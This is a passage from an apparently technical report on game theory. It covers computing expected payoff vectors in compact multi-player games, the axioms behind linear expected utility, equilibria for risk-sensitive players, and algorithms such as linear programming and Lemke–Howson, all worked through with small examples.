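Faster arithmetic helps only a little, because a program that computes a payoff vector from a full table must still read every one of player i's payoffs. The program can average out one opponent at a time, which shrinks the remaining table by a factor of m at each step. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden remark in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* that many problems about large games look easy "for the wrong reason", because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, which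 is already enormous.

A short description of the payoffs is useful here only if it also provides a faster way to average them. *Avoiding the Worst* considers games in which a circuit computes any single payoff on request, which removes the need to store the payoff table. But a payoff vector is an average over all combinations of the opponents' options, and computing those payoffs one by one takes as long as it does with a stored table.

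### Adding up payoffs over pairs

The simplest shortcut applies when a player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each opponent. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with every other player, using the same option in all of them, and adds up the results. If M_ij is the matrix of player i's payoffs against player j, the payoff vector is

v_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j,

with the sum running over the other players. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each opponent contributes separately. According to Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, this cuts the number of payoffs that go into one player's expected payoff from about mᴺ to about N·m². Storing the whole game takes N(N − 1)m² numbers, which for the seven-player Diplomacy game would be 18,522.

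The three-player example does not have this form, because A yields a positive payoff only if both other players choose it. Suppose instead that A yielded 2 for each other player who chose it. The payoff would still be 4 with two such players and 0 with none, but it would be 2 instead of 0 with one. Player 1's vector would be (2y + 2z, 1) instead of (4yz, 1). At y = z = 1/2, A's expected payoff would be 2 instead of 1.

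Unlike in the original game, A's expected payoff would also be the same, 2, whether the other two players shared a coin, always chose differently or chose independently. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, prove a related result for players who learn from past rounds. For each option, a player can record how often each opponent chose it, or how often each possible number of opponents chose it. The two records generally lead to different beliefs about the next round, but they give the same expected payoffs in the pairwise games the paper studies.

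Pairwise sums take little computation because they leave out effects that depend on several opponents at once. This makes them a poor fit for a joint venture that needs every partner, but they may suit a firm that competes separately with each rival.

Equilibria can be hard to find even when expected payoffs are easy to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) cites a proof by Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues about polymatrix games with two options per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The proof shows that finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below about 0.088. PPAD is a class of search problems whose hardest members have no known efficient algorithm.

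### Other compact forms

Some other ways of combining pairwise payoffs, besides adding them, also permit a shortcut. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had asked about games in which a player receives the largest of the pairwise payoffs instead of their sum, so that expectations no longer add up. Dai found a fast method that computes, for each opponent's option, the probability that this option supplies the largest payoff. This is the probability that the opponent chooses it multiplied by the probability that all the other pairings pay less. The same method works for the smallest payoff, so it covers the three-player example, where A pays the smaller of two pairwise payoffs, each 4 if that opponent chooses A and 0 otherwise. But Dai also shows that some rules for combining pairwise payoffs make the expectation NP-hard to compute, so no efficient method exists for them unless P = NP.

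Anonymous games are also compact, because a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each option but not on who they are. Kara and Başar calculate that, with five players and three options, this reduces each player's table from 243 entries to 45. The three-player example is anonymous too, so six cells were enough to describe it. To find a payoff vector, a program can add the opponents one at a time and update the probability of each count. With y = 0.8 and z = 0.5, the probability that neither opponent chooses A is 0.1, that exactly one does is 0.5, and that both do is 0.4. The expected payoff of A is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, as before.

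The table below shows how many payoffs each form stores for all players together.

| Players | Options each | Full table | Anonymous | Pairwise sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,215 | 225 | 180 |
| 20 | 2 | 20,971,520 | 800 | 1,520 |
| 7 | 21 | 12,607,619,787 | 33,843,810 | 18,522 |

In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of a few neighbours in a network. If 20 players have two options and three neighbours each, every player needs a table of 16 entries, for a total of 320. *Action-Graph Games*, by Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, presents a single representation that is compact whenever the graphical, anonymous or pairwise form is, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing expected payoffs with it.

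A single player can also have too many options to list. A guard who can protect five of 20 sites has 15,504 ways to choose them. If the payoff depends only on whether an attacker's target is protected, only the probability of protection at each site matters, so 20 numbers can replace 15,504. Chan and colleagues prove that this works whenever payoffs are linear in each player's vector of choices. The expected payoff is then the inner product of the 20 coverage probabilities and a payoff vector of the same length. Removing the exponential growth with the number of players still requires one of the other shortcuts.

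In games with several moves, whether the expected payoff is linear can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a poker player opens with probability p and, if an opponent raises, calls with probability q. The payoff then contains pq, a product of two of the player's own probabilities, so it is not linear in them. The sequence form, which Chan and colleagues include among their examples, makes the payoff linear by treating the probability of the whole sequence, here pq, as a single variable.

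### Estimating payoffs by sampling

When no compact form is available, a program can estimate the payoff vector by sampling. It draws one option for each opponent from their current mixed strategies, looks up the payoff of each of player i's options against that draw, and averages over many draws. The average converges to the true vector because each entry of v_i is an expected value. In the three-player example with y = z = 1/2, each draw gives A a payoff of 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The standard error is about 0.17 after 100 draws and 0.017 after 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws.

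Gemp and colleagues use samples of joint play to estimate a matrix for each pair of players, averaging over everyone else's actions. If z = 1/2, for example, player 1's matrix against player 2 has the rows (2, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. Multiplying it by (y, 1 − y) gives (2y, 1), which are the correct expected payoffs for A and B while z stays at 1/2. If z rises to 0.8, the 2 must become 3.2. The game between two players reduces to a two-player game only while everyone else's strategies are fixed, so the program has to re-estimate the matrices as the strategies change.

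The order of the steps matters when a program uses sampled payoffs to choose an option. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which the opponent uses two columns equally often. Option 1 always yields 0, option 2 yields 1 in the first column and −2 in the second, and option 3 yields −2 in the first and 1 in the second. The expected payoffs are (0, −0.5, −0.5), so option 1 is best. But a program that picks the best option after each draw will always choose option 2 or option 3. Linear operations give the same result whether they are applied before or after averaging, but taking a maximum is not linear.

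### Common errors

A common mistake is to count a player's own probabilities twice. With rows mixed (0.2, 0.8) and columns mixed equally, weighting each payoff by the probability of its cell and adding along each row gives (0.3, 0.4). These are the rows' contributions to the expected payoff, which is their sum, 0.7. Mistaking them for the payoff vector and multiplying by the row probabilities again gives 0.38. It also makes row 2 look better, although row 1's expected payoff is three times as large. One test for this mistake is to change player i's own strategy and recompute v_i, which should stay the same. Another is to set every payoff to 1, which should make every entry of v_i equal to 1.

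Swapped axes are harder to notice, because software packages follow different conventions. In the Python library QuantEcon, each player's own option comes first in that player's payoff array, and Kusano and Oyama warn users about this in *normal_form_game*. The game theory package Gambit takes two matrices that both have the row player's options first. Its documentation builds a symmetric game from a matrix with rows (8, 2) and (10, 5), and has to transpose it for the column player. The column player's second option is then better whatever the row player does, whereas without the transposition the first option would always be better.

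Lists of payoffs can cause the same problem. Gambit's *The strategic game (.nfg) file format, payoff version* lists payoffs for all the first player's options before advancing the second player's, whereas many programs fill a table one row at a time. The two-player example in this report cannot reveal a swap because its table is the same after transposition. A better test uses a game in which the players have different numbers of options and every payoff is different. The test assigns each opponent a pure strategy and compares v_i with the payoffs in the original table.

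Someone working from records of past play can mistake correlated choices for independent ones. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a crossing. Each receives 4 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver receives 5 and the other receives 1. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden describe a traffic light that lets one driver go and stops the other, with equal chances for each. Each driver stops half the time and receives 3 on average. Someone who saw only those frequencies and multiplied them would assign probability 1/4 to both drivers going, which never happens under the light, and would calculate an average payoff of 2.5.

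This can go wrong even without a signal. If two players choose A with probability 0.9 for the first hundred rounds and 0.1 for the next hundred, each chooses A about half the time overall. But they both choose A in about 41% of rounds, not 25%, even though they randomise independently in every round. For a third player in the three-player example, A would have earned about 1.64 a round, while the formula gives 1 when applied to the overall frequencies. One can check for this by comparing how often each combination occurred with the product of the separate frequencies, or by averaging the payoffs round by round and seeing whether the formula gives the same figure.

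## Checking that payoffs are linear in probabilities

The formula u_i = ⟨x_i, v_i⟩ holds only for a player who values a mixture of two options at the average of their separate values. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed axioms about how a person ranks gambles. These axioms rule out any bonus for randomising, such as x(1 − x).

### The independence axiom

Crawford (1990) lists four axioms in *Equilibrium without Independence*. Completeness means that the player can compare any two gambles, transitivity means that the comparisons never run in a circle, and continuity means that a tiny change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference. With these three axioms alone, a continuous function of the probabilities describes the player's choices, but the function may be nonlinear.

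The fourth axiom, independence, makes payoffs linear in probabilities. Independence means that, for any gambles A, B and C and any positive probability p, A is at least as good as B if and only if "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C". The usual argument for the axiom is that C is the same in both gambles and so should not affect the choice.

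Independence rules out the bonus. Suppose the row player finds rows 1 and 2 equally good against some strategy of the column player. Let A be row 1, and let both B and C be row 2. Then an even mix of rows 1 and 2 must be as good as an even mix of row 2 with itself, which is row 2.

The numbers in the payoff table come from the same reasoning. The row player in the two-player example has a best outcome (3), a middle one (1) and a worst one (0). By continuity, there is a probability r at which the player is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability r and the worst otherwise. In any gamble that gives the best, middle and worst outcomes with probabilities a, b and c, the player is, by independence, indifferent to replacing the middle outcome with its equivalent gamble. The result is a gamble between the best and worst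 outcomes, with probability a + rb of the best. The player wants this probability to be as high as possible, and so ranks all gambles by a + rb, which is linear in the probabilities.

Multiplying by 3 gives 3a + 3rb, which matches the table if r = 1/3. To write 3, 1 and 0 in the table is therefore to claim that the row player would accept a one-third chance of the best outcome in exchange for the middle one. As *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes in stating the general theorem, only the zero point and the unit of such numbers are arbitrary. The numbers 13, 11 and 10 would describe the same preferences, but 9, 1 and 0 would not.

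### Fishburn's axioms for games

This argument uses averages of gambles that players without a shared randomizing device cannot always produce. *Axioms for expected utility in n-person games* (Fishburn, 1976) notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to a set of gambles that contains every average of its members. The outcome distributions that players can produce with mixed strategies do not generally form such a set.

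One solution is to assume that each player also has preferences over the shared-coin gambles, even though these gambles are not available in the game. Fishburn instead stated axioms for preferences over combinations of mixed strategies alone. He proved that these axioms are necessary and sufficient for a multilinear expected payoff, with the same freedom to choose a zero and a unit. *Multilinear Expected Utility* extends this approach to more general sets of options, including infinite ones.

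*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) describes a related system for two players that Fishburn and Fred Roberts published in 1978. The system's axioms average one player's strategy at a time and hold the other's fixed. Applying independence to each player separately would not be enough, because any ranking that rises with both x and y satisfies independence in each direction, however it trades one against the other.

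The crucial axiom therefore compares changes by different players. Suppose combination P is worse than combination Q, but a switch by one player in P and a switch by one player in Q would lead to equally good results. If each switch goes only the same fraction of the way, the axiom requires the result from P to remain worse than the result from Q. In the two-player example, let P be row 2 and column 2, which pays the row player 1, and let Q be row 1 and column 1, which pays 3. If the column player switches in P and the row player switches in Q, both combinations become row 2 and column 1, which pays 0. Halfway there, the payoffs are 0.5 from P and 1.5 from Q, so the result from P is still worse.

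Khan and colleagues use this system to settle when a two-player game is zero-sum. They prove that if the players rank all mixed strategies, as well as the cells of the table, in opposite orders, then a change of zero and unit makes their payoffs sum to zero. Opposite rankings of the cells alone are not enough. Suppose the column player's losses were 9, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 1 and 0. Both players would then prefer row 2 and column 2 to a combination in which the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/4 and the column player chooses column 1, because the row player would get 1 instead of 3/4 and the column player would lose 1 instead of 9/4.

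### Money is not utility

The axioms guarantee that some set of numbers makes the formula work, but dollar amounts may not be the right ones. Suppose the prizes in the two-player example are $3 and $1, and the row player's utility is the square root of the amount won. If column 1 has probability q, row 1 is worth √3·q and row 2 is worth 1 − q. The two rows are equally good when q is about 0.366, whereas using dollars as payoffs would give 0.25. The row player's equilibrium probabilities stay at 1/4 and 3/4 if the column player cares only about expected dollars, because those probabilities depend on the column player's payoffs.

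Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, trace the distinction between money and its utility to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A player is risk-averse about money if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, but that player's expected utility is still linear in the probabilities. The formula therefore still holds when the entries in the payoff table are utilities rather than dollar amounts.

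No such remedy exists for an investor who values a gamble at its expected return minus some multiple of its variance, as is common in portfolio theory. The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, which is not linear in the probabilities. The multiple also depends on the units, so a multiple of 0.1 for returns in dollars becomes 0.001 for returns in cents.

### A row player who refuses to mix

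Crawford showed that preferences of this kind can leave a game without any equilibrium. His example is a zero-sum game in money with prizes a and b on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the two-player example is the case with $3 and $1. Suppose the column player cares only about the expected loss, while the row player values a gamble at its mean minus 0.1 times its variance. If column 1 has probability q, the rows are worth

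row 1: 3q − 0.9q(1 − q)

row 2: (1 − q) − 0.1q(1 − q).

The two rows tie when q = √5.25 − 2, or about 0.291, and each is then worth about 0.6881. An even mix of the rows pays $3 with probability 0.146, $1 with probability 0.354 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 0.7913 and its variance is 1.0390, so it is worth about 0.6874, less than either row.

The loss arises because the rows have different means, 0.874 and 0.709, so uncertainty about which row will come up adds to the variance. If the row player chooses row 1 with probability p, the penalty is 0.1 × p(1 − p) × 0.165². This has the same form as the bonus for randomising, with the sign reversed. The penalty is always less than a tenth of a cent, but that is enough to stop the row player from mixing.

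This player chooses row 2 when q is below 0.291 and row 1 when q is above 0.291. At q = 0.291 either row is optimal, but no mixture of them is. The column player therefore always faces a pure strategy and has a single best reply to it, so any equilibrium would have to be in pure strategies. This game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so it has no equilibrium.

The problem would not show up if the prizes were equal. If both were $3 and both players chose evenly, the row player would win $3 with probability 1/2 whatever either player did alone. Neither player could change the distribution of money, so neither would have a reason to switch. Crawford credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with showing that a finite two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and equally often in every column.

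A taste for mixing does not cause this problem, because Nash's existence theorem still holds if each player's preferences are continuous and a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two. Suppose the row player adds 0.1 times the variance instead of subtracting it. The game then has an equilibrium in which row 1 has probability 1/4 and column 1 has probability about 0.216. Playing row 1 with probability 1/4 is now the row player's only best response, so the row player has a reason to use the equilibrium odds.

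Crawford reviews an experiment in which Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang asked people to rank two gambles and a third that randomised between them. Under linearity, the third gamble should never rank above or below both of the others, but 45% of the observations were inconsistent with linearity. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. Three later studies also found strong evidence against independence, with violations split about equally between liking and disliking mixtures.

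Some of these violations may be errors. A person who ranked the three gambles at random would violate linearity two-thirds of the time, with the violations split evenly between the two directions. The subjects were also choosing between gambles, not playing games. Still, the evidence gives little support for assuming that players always like mixing, as the extension of Nash's theorem would require.

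### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford fixes this by letting the players' beliefs be mixed even if their choices are not. A Nash equilibrium requires a player to be as uncertain about their own choice as the opponent is. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player may pick a best response, and the opponent's belief must be an average of that player's best responses.

In the example, the column player believes that row 1 has probability 1/4, which makes the two columns equally good. The row player believes that column 1 has probability 0.291, which makes the two rows equally good. The row player then chooses a single row to avoid the penalty for mixing. The column player cannot tell which row it will be, so the belief of 1/4 is consistent with the row player's willingness to choose either one.

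The existence proof replaces the players with imaginary ones who do not mind mixing. For each level of value, Crawford takes the set of strategies that reach it and adds all averages of those strategies. At the tie in the example, only the two pure rows reach 0.6881. Adding their averages fills in the segment between them, so the imaginary row player is content with any mixture, including 1/4. Because the imaginary players have continuous preferences and never mind mixing, they have a Nash equilibrium by a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1952. Each strategy in that equilibrium is an average of the real player's best responses, so it is a suitable belief for the opponent to hold about that player.

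If the players' preferences satisfy independence, an average of best responses is a best response, so the same probabilities are in equilibrium whether we read them as actions or as beliefs. Without independence, an equilibrium in beliefs can exist when there is none in actions, although it doesn't determine which row the row player will choose.

### How often mixed equilibria survive

Fiat and Papadimitriou argue that the example is typical. They consider a player who values a mixture of two strategies strictly less than the average of their values whenever the strategies lead to different distributions of payoffs. Such a mixture is worth less than the better of the two strategies, so the player never mixes unless two strategies give identical distributions, which cannot happen if all of the player's payoffs are different. A small random error in every payoff almost certainly makes them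 all different, and so eliminates the mixed equilibria.

Pure equilibria are unaffected, so both of those in the three-player example remain. But many games have no pure equilibrium. In large games with random payoffs, the probability that one exists approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The remaining 37% or so would have no equilibrium at all. These percentages are for random payoffs and may differ for the games that people play.

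Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, found that the condition in this theorem is stricter than it looks. Subtracting the variance from the expected payoff, Fiat and Papadimitriou's leading example, does not satisfy it. A bet that wins or loses $1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as one that wins $2 with probability 1/8, loses $2 with probability 1/8 and otherwise pays nothing. The distributions differ, but mixing the two bets does not lower their value to a player who subtracts the variance.

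Mixed equilibria are still rare for players who subtract the variance, but Mavronicolas and Monien derive this from a different theorem. Fiat and Papadimitriou had given a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium for such players. Mavronicolas and Monien found errors in that proof and supplied a new one.

A shared signal can produce an equilibrium where private randomising cannot. Brautbar, Kearns and Syed show in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* that, apart from a class of degenerate games, a two-player game has a risk-sensitive Nash equilibrium only if it has a pure one. But every game has a risk-sensitive correlated equilibrium, in which a third party randomises. That existence result depends on how players treat risk. Fiat and Papadimitriou observe that if players value a gamble at the midpoint between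 its best and worst possible payoffs, Crawford's game has no correlated equilibrium either.

### Which randomness counts

So far, the row player has combined two sources of chance, their own randomising and the column player's, into a single gamble. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider players who treat the two sources as separate stages. Such a player replaces each second-stage gamble with the certain amount that is equally good, then evaluates the first stage. For these players, the order of the stages matters. The two-player example shows this when column 1 has probability 0.291 and each row alone is worth 0.6881.

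| How the row player sees an even mix | Value |
|---|---|
| As a single gamble | 0.6874 |
| Own coin first, then the column | 0.6881 |
| The column first, then own coin | 0.6948 |

If the coin comes first, it selects between two rows that are both worth 0.6881, so mixing does not lower the player's payoff. Dekel and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has an equilibrium when both players see the game this way. If the column comes first, the coin hedges against the choice of column. An even mix is then worth 1.275 against column 1 and 0.475 against column 2, compared with 3 and 0 for row 1 alone. The hedge favours mixing in this game, but Dekel and colleagues give another game that has no equilibrium when a player sees the column as coming first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hoped for a theory with room for "a specific utility or disutility of gambling", and thought it would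 require changing the axiom that merges the stages.

Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, apply the risk penalty to each pure strategy separately, which has the same effect as putting the player's own coin first. They study fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. They prove that when each player has two options, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium if one option's lead over the other changes sign finitely many times as the opponent's probability varies. In the two-player example, it changes sign once for each player, so the frequencies approach 1/4 for row 1 and 0.291 for column 1, even though the row player plays a pure strategy in every round.

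This result is fragile. Liang and colleagues construct a game with two rows and three columns in which a continuous-time version of fictitious play fails to converge. Its row player cares about the average payoff in some worst fraction of cases, known as conditional value-at-risk. When players maximise expected payoffs, fictitious play converges in games of this size, apart from degenerate cases.

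Risk aversion can also make equilibria easier to find. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) combine risk aversion with bounded rationality, meaning that players do not always choose their best option. They obtain a class of equilibria that algorithms can compute efficiently for any number of players.

In other games the payoffs themselves are uncertain. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) studies players who estimate their payoffs from data and guard against errors in the estimates. In one example, a player earns 1 for matching the opponent in the first state of the world, 1 for differing in the second, and 0 otherwise. The player knows only that the probability of the first state is between 0.3 and 0.7, and prepares for the worst value in that range.

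If the opponent always chooses the first option, either pure strategy guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.3. An even mix guarantees 0.5, because it succeeds half the time in both states. The payoff is no longer an inner product of the player's probabilities with the values of the pure strategies, which would be 0.3 for any mix. But the curvature now favours mixing, and an equilibrium always exists under mild conditions. Knowing that players are "risk-averse" is therefore not enough to determine whether a game has an equilibrium. It also matters whether they fear uncertainty about the world, about their opponents or about their own randomization.

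### Equilibria from rankings

A modeller may have only rankings, not payoffs. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) uses voting theory to define mixed equilibrium in this case, which Vincent Conitzer had conjectured was impossible without numerical utilities. Each player ranks their own options for every combination of choices by the other players. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination, and a voting rule chooses the best response. If several options tie for first place, any mixture of them is a best response.

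An equilibrium exists if the set of winners does not jump as the weights change. Many familiar voting rules meet this condition, including the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its position on each ballot. Expected points are linear in the opponents' probabilities, so the Borda count turns the rankings back into an ordinary finite game with points as payoffs.

In the two-player example, column 1 produces a ballot that ranks row 1 first, and column 2 produces one that ranks row 2 first. Under the Borda count, row 1 wins if column 1 has a probability above 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2) for both players instead of (1/4, 3/4). The rankings show that the row player wants to match, but not that matching on the first option has three times the payoff of matching on the second. If the ballots use the payoffs 3, 1 and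 0 as scores, the equilibrium is again (1/4, 3/4).

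## Finding best responses and equilibria

A player who ranks gambles by expected payoff can find a best response by looking for the largest entry of the payoff vector v_i. The expected payoff ⟨x_i, v_i⟩ is a weighted average of the entries of v_i, so it cannot exceed the largest entry, and the pure strategy with that entry achieves it. At least one pure strategy is therefore a best response, whatever the other players do. Geometrically, the linear function ⟨x_i, v_i⟩ reaches its maximum over the simplex at a corner.

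A mixture does as well as the best pure strategy only if every option in its support has the maximum payoff. Suppose the payoff vector is (2, 5, 5). Any mixture of options 2 and 3 has an expected payoff of 5. Moving 0.1 of probability to option 1 lowers the expected payoff by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the player cannot recover this loss because no option yields more than 5. The best responses therefore form the edge of the triangle between options 2 and 3. In general, they form the face of the simplex whose corners are the best pure strategies.

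In 1951, Nash turned this into a condition for equilibrium, that each player uses an option only if no other option has a higher expected payoff. The options a player uses must therefore have equal expected payoffs, which the studies of tennis serves tested, and the unused options must not have higher ones. It is easy to forget to check the unused options. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose an opponent shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Rock and paper then have the same expected payoff, −1/6, but a player who mixes them would do better to play scissors, which has an expected payoff of 1/3.

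### Measuring the possible gain

The most that player i can gain by switching alone is

g_i = max_k v_i(k) − ⟨x_i, v_i⟩.

Player i's possible gain from switching strategies is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x_i is a best response. A combination of strategies is therefore an equilibrium if and only if every player's possible gain is zero. Comparing the pure strategies is enough to check this, even though there are infinitely many mixed ones. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, call this gain regret, but in the theory of learning, regret usually means a total over past rounds.

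When both players in the two-player example mix evenly, the row player's payoff vector is (1.5, 0.5) and the expected payoff is 1, so the possible gain is 0.5. The column player's payoff vector is (−1.5, −0.5) and the expected payoff is −1, so the possible gain is also 0.5. At the equilibrium, where both players choose their first option with probability 1/4, both possible gains are zero.

In a zero-sum game, the gains also bound the value. The row player can get at most 1.5 against an even mix of columns, so the value is at most 1.5. An even mix of rows guarantees the row player at least 0.5, so the value is at least 0.5. The gap between these bounds is 1, the sum of the two gains. A program that is still searching for an equilibrium can therefore report the gap between its current bounds on the value.

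The equal-payoff condition also implies that every strict equilibrium is pure. If a player gives two pure strategies positive probability in equilibrium, each of them alone is also a best response, so the player has more than one best response and the equilibrium is not strict.

### Whose payoffs determine the mix

In a two-player game, the equal-payoff condition for one player restricts the other player's probabilities. Suppose the row player's payoff at row 1 and column 1 rises from 3 to 8, while the column player's loss there stays at 3, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. The rows are equally good when 8q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/9. The columns are equally good when 3p = 1 − p, as before, so p is still 1/4.

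The row player's favourite outcome has become much more valuable, yet the row player chooses row 1 no more often. The column player, whose payoffs have not changed, chooses column 1 less often, so the row player's expected payoff rises only from 3/4 to 8/9. If the column player's loss also rose to 8, the row player would choose row 1 less often, with probability 1/9, because the column player would have a stronger reason to avoid column 1.

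### Dominance by a mixture

A strategy dominates another if it gives the player a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. Nash noted that it is enough to check this against the others' pure strategies, since payoffs against mixed strategies are averages of the payoffs against pure ones. A dominated strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the player could do better by switching to the strategy that dominates it.

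A mixed strategy can dominate a row that no other single row dominates. Suppose a player has three rows, with payoffs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) against the opponent's two columns. Neither of the first two rows dominates the third, because each gives 0 in one of the columns. But playing each of them half the time gives an expected payoff of 2 in both columns, which is better than row 3's payoff of 1. Any other mixture of rows 1 and 2 that plays row 1 with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 also dominates row 3.

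Removing a dominated option for one player can make another player's option dominated. Suppose column 1 gives the column player a payoff of 2 against rows 1 and 2 and 0 against row 3, while column 2 gives 1, 1 and 5. Column 2 is worth choosing only if row 3 is likely enough. Once row 3 is removed as dominated, column 1 dominates column 2, and row 1 is the best reply to column 1. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, at row 1 and column 1, although neither column was dominated at the start.

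### Nash's existence proof

One can prove that an equilibrium exists by replacing each player's strategy with a best response and finding a combination that stays the same, but the proof must handle best responses that change abruptly. In the two-player example, the row player's best response switches from row 2 to row 1 as the probability of column 1 passes 1/4. Nash's 1950 proof handled this with a theorem about maps that can have many values at a point. The 1951 proof instead uses small, continuous adjustments towards better options.

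For each option k, let g_i(k) be the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's current expected payoff, or zero if it does not exceed it. The new probability of the option is

x_i′(k) = (x_i(k) + g_i(k)) / (1 + Σ_l g_i(l)).

The numerator gives extra weight to options that are better than the current mixture, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. At the even mix in the two-player example, row 1 gives the row player 0.5 more than the current payoff, so its new probability is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. Column 2 gives the column player 0.5 more than the current payoff, so the probability of column 1 falls to 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3.

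The map is continuous and takes the product of the simplices into itself, so it has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Every fixed point is an equilibrium. Among the options that a player plays with positive probability, at least one has an expected payoff no higher than the current mixture's, so the map adds nothing to its numerator. Its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1, which means that every g_i(k) is zero. No option then has a higher expected payoff than the current mixture, so the player cannot gain by switching. Conversely, at an equilibrium every g_i(k) is zero and the map changes nothing.

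The proof does not give a way to reach the equilibrium. In the example, the first step moves the row player's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, further from its equilibrium value of 1/4. A second step moves the row player's probability to 0.7 and the column player's to about 0.214. Nash used the same map to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries. A game that treats all players alike, such as the three-player example, therefore always has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy.

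### Solving two-player games

For a small game, the quickest method is to write down the equal-payoff equations and solve them, as above. The solution is an equilibrium only if no probability is negative and no unused option has a higher payoff than the options in use. Suppose row 1 gives payoffs of 3 and 2 in the two columns, while row 2 gives 1 in both. If q is the probability of the first column, equal payoffs require 3q + 2(1 − q) = 1, so q = −1. No strategy of the column player makes the rows equally good, because row 1 always gives a higher payoff.

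Larger zero-sum games call for linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. In the two-player example, the row player looks for the highest guaranteed payoff w:

maximise w, subject to 3x₁ ≥ w, x₂ ≥ w, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The row player's program needs a payoff constraint for each pure column but none for mixed columns, because some pure column is always a best response for the opponent. The solution is x₁ = 1/4 and w = 3/4. The column player's program minimises the largest payoff of any row and has the same optimal value, by the minimax theorem. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

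Fischer and Gupte (2023), in *Multilinear Formulations for Computing a Nash Equilibrium of Multi-Player Games*, describe a program for general two-player games that shows why zero-sum games are easier. Let A and B be the two players' payoff matrices. The program chooses the strategies x and y and two numbers, p and q, to maximise

xᵀAy + xᵀBy − p − q,

where p must be at least the payoff of every row and q at least the payoff of every column. With p and q as small as possible, this expression is minus the sum of the players' gains, so its maximum is zero and only equilibria reach it. In a zero-sum game the first two terms cancel, which leaves two separate linear programs. In the modified example with payoffs of 8 and −3, they leave 5x₁y₁. This product of two unknowns makes the problem nonlinear.

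Another approach is to guess each player's support. Once the supports are fixed, the equilibrium conditions in a two-player game are linear. Each player's pure strategies in the support must give equal expected payoffs, the others must not give more, and the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. In the two-player example, each player has three possible supports, so there are nine pairs. The four pairs where both players use a pure strategy fail because none is an equilibrium. The four where only one player mixes fail because, in this game, a player who faces a pure strategy has only one best response. The remaining pair gives the mixed equilibrium.

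With ten options each, there are 1,023² pairs of supports, or about a million. If the game has no ties of the kind discussed below, both supports in an equilibrium have the same size, which leaves 184,755 pairs. This number still grows exponentially with the number of options, but Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, observe that programs of this type are often fast in practice. One reason may be that many games have equilibria with small supports. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) recounts that a program that tries small supports first usually succeeds on large random games, because most of them have an equilibrium with two options in each support. The rare failures took so long that the average running time was still poor. The paper gives an algorithm whose expected running time is polynomial for random games in which every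 payoff is 0 or 1.

Lemke and Howson published the best-known exact method in 1964. In equilibrium, every option is either unused or a best response. The method follows a path along which every option but one must meet this condition, and it stops when the exempt option meets it too.

In the two-player example, let row 1 be the exempt option. The path first reaches row 1 and column 2, where the column player is best responding but the row player uses row 1 even though row 2 has a higher payoff. The row player then shifts probability from row 1 to row 2. When the probability of row 1 falls to 1/4, column 1 becomes as good as column 2, so the column player can shift probability from column 2 to column 1 without breaking the rule. When the probability of column 1 reaches 1/4, row 1 becomes as good as row 2, so the exempt option satisfies the rule and the path ends at the equilibrium.

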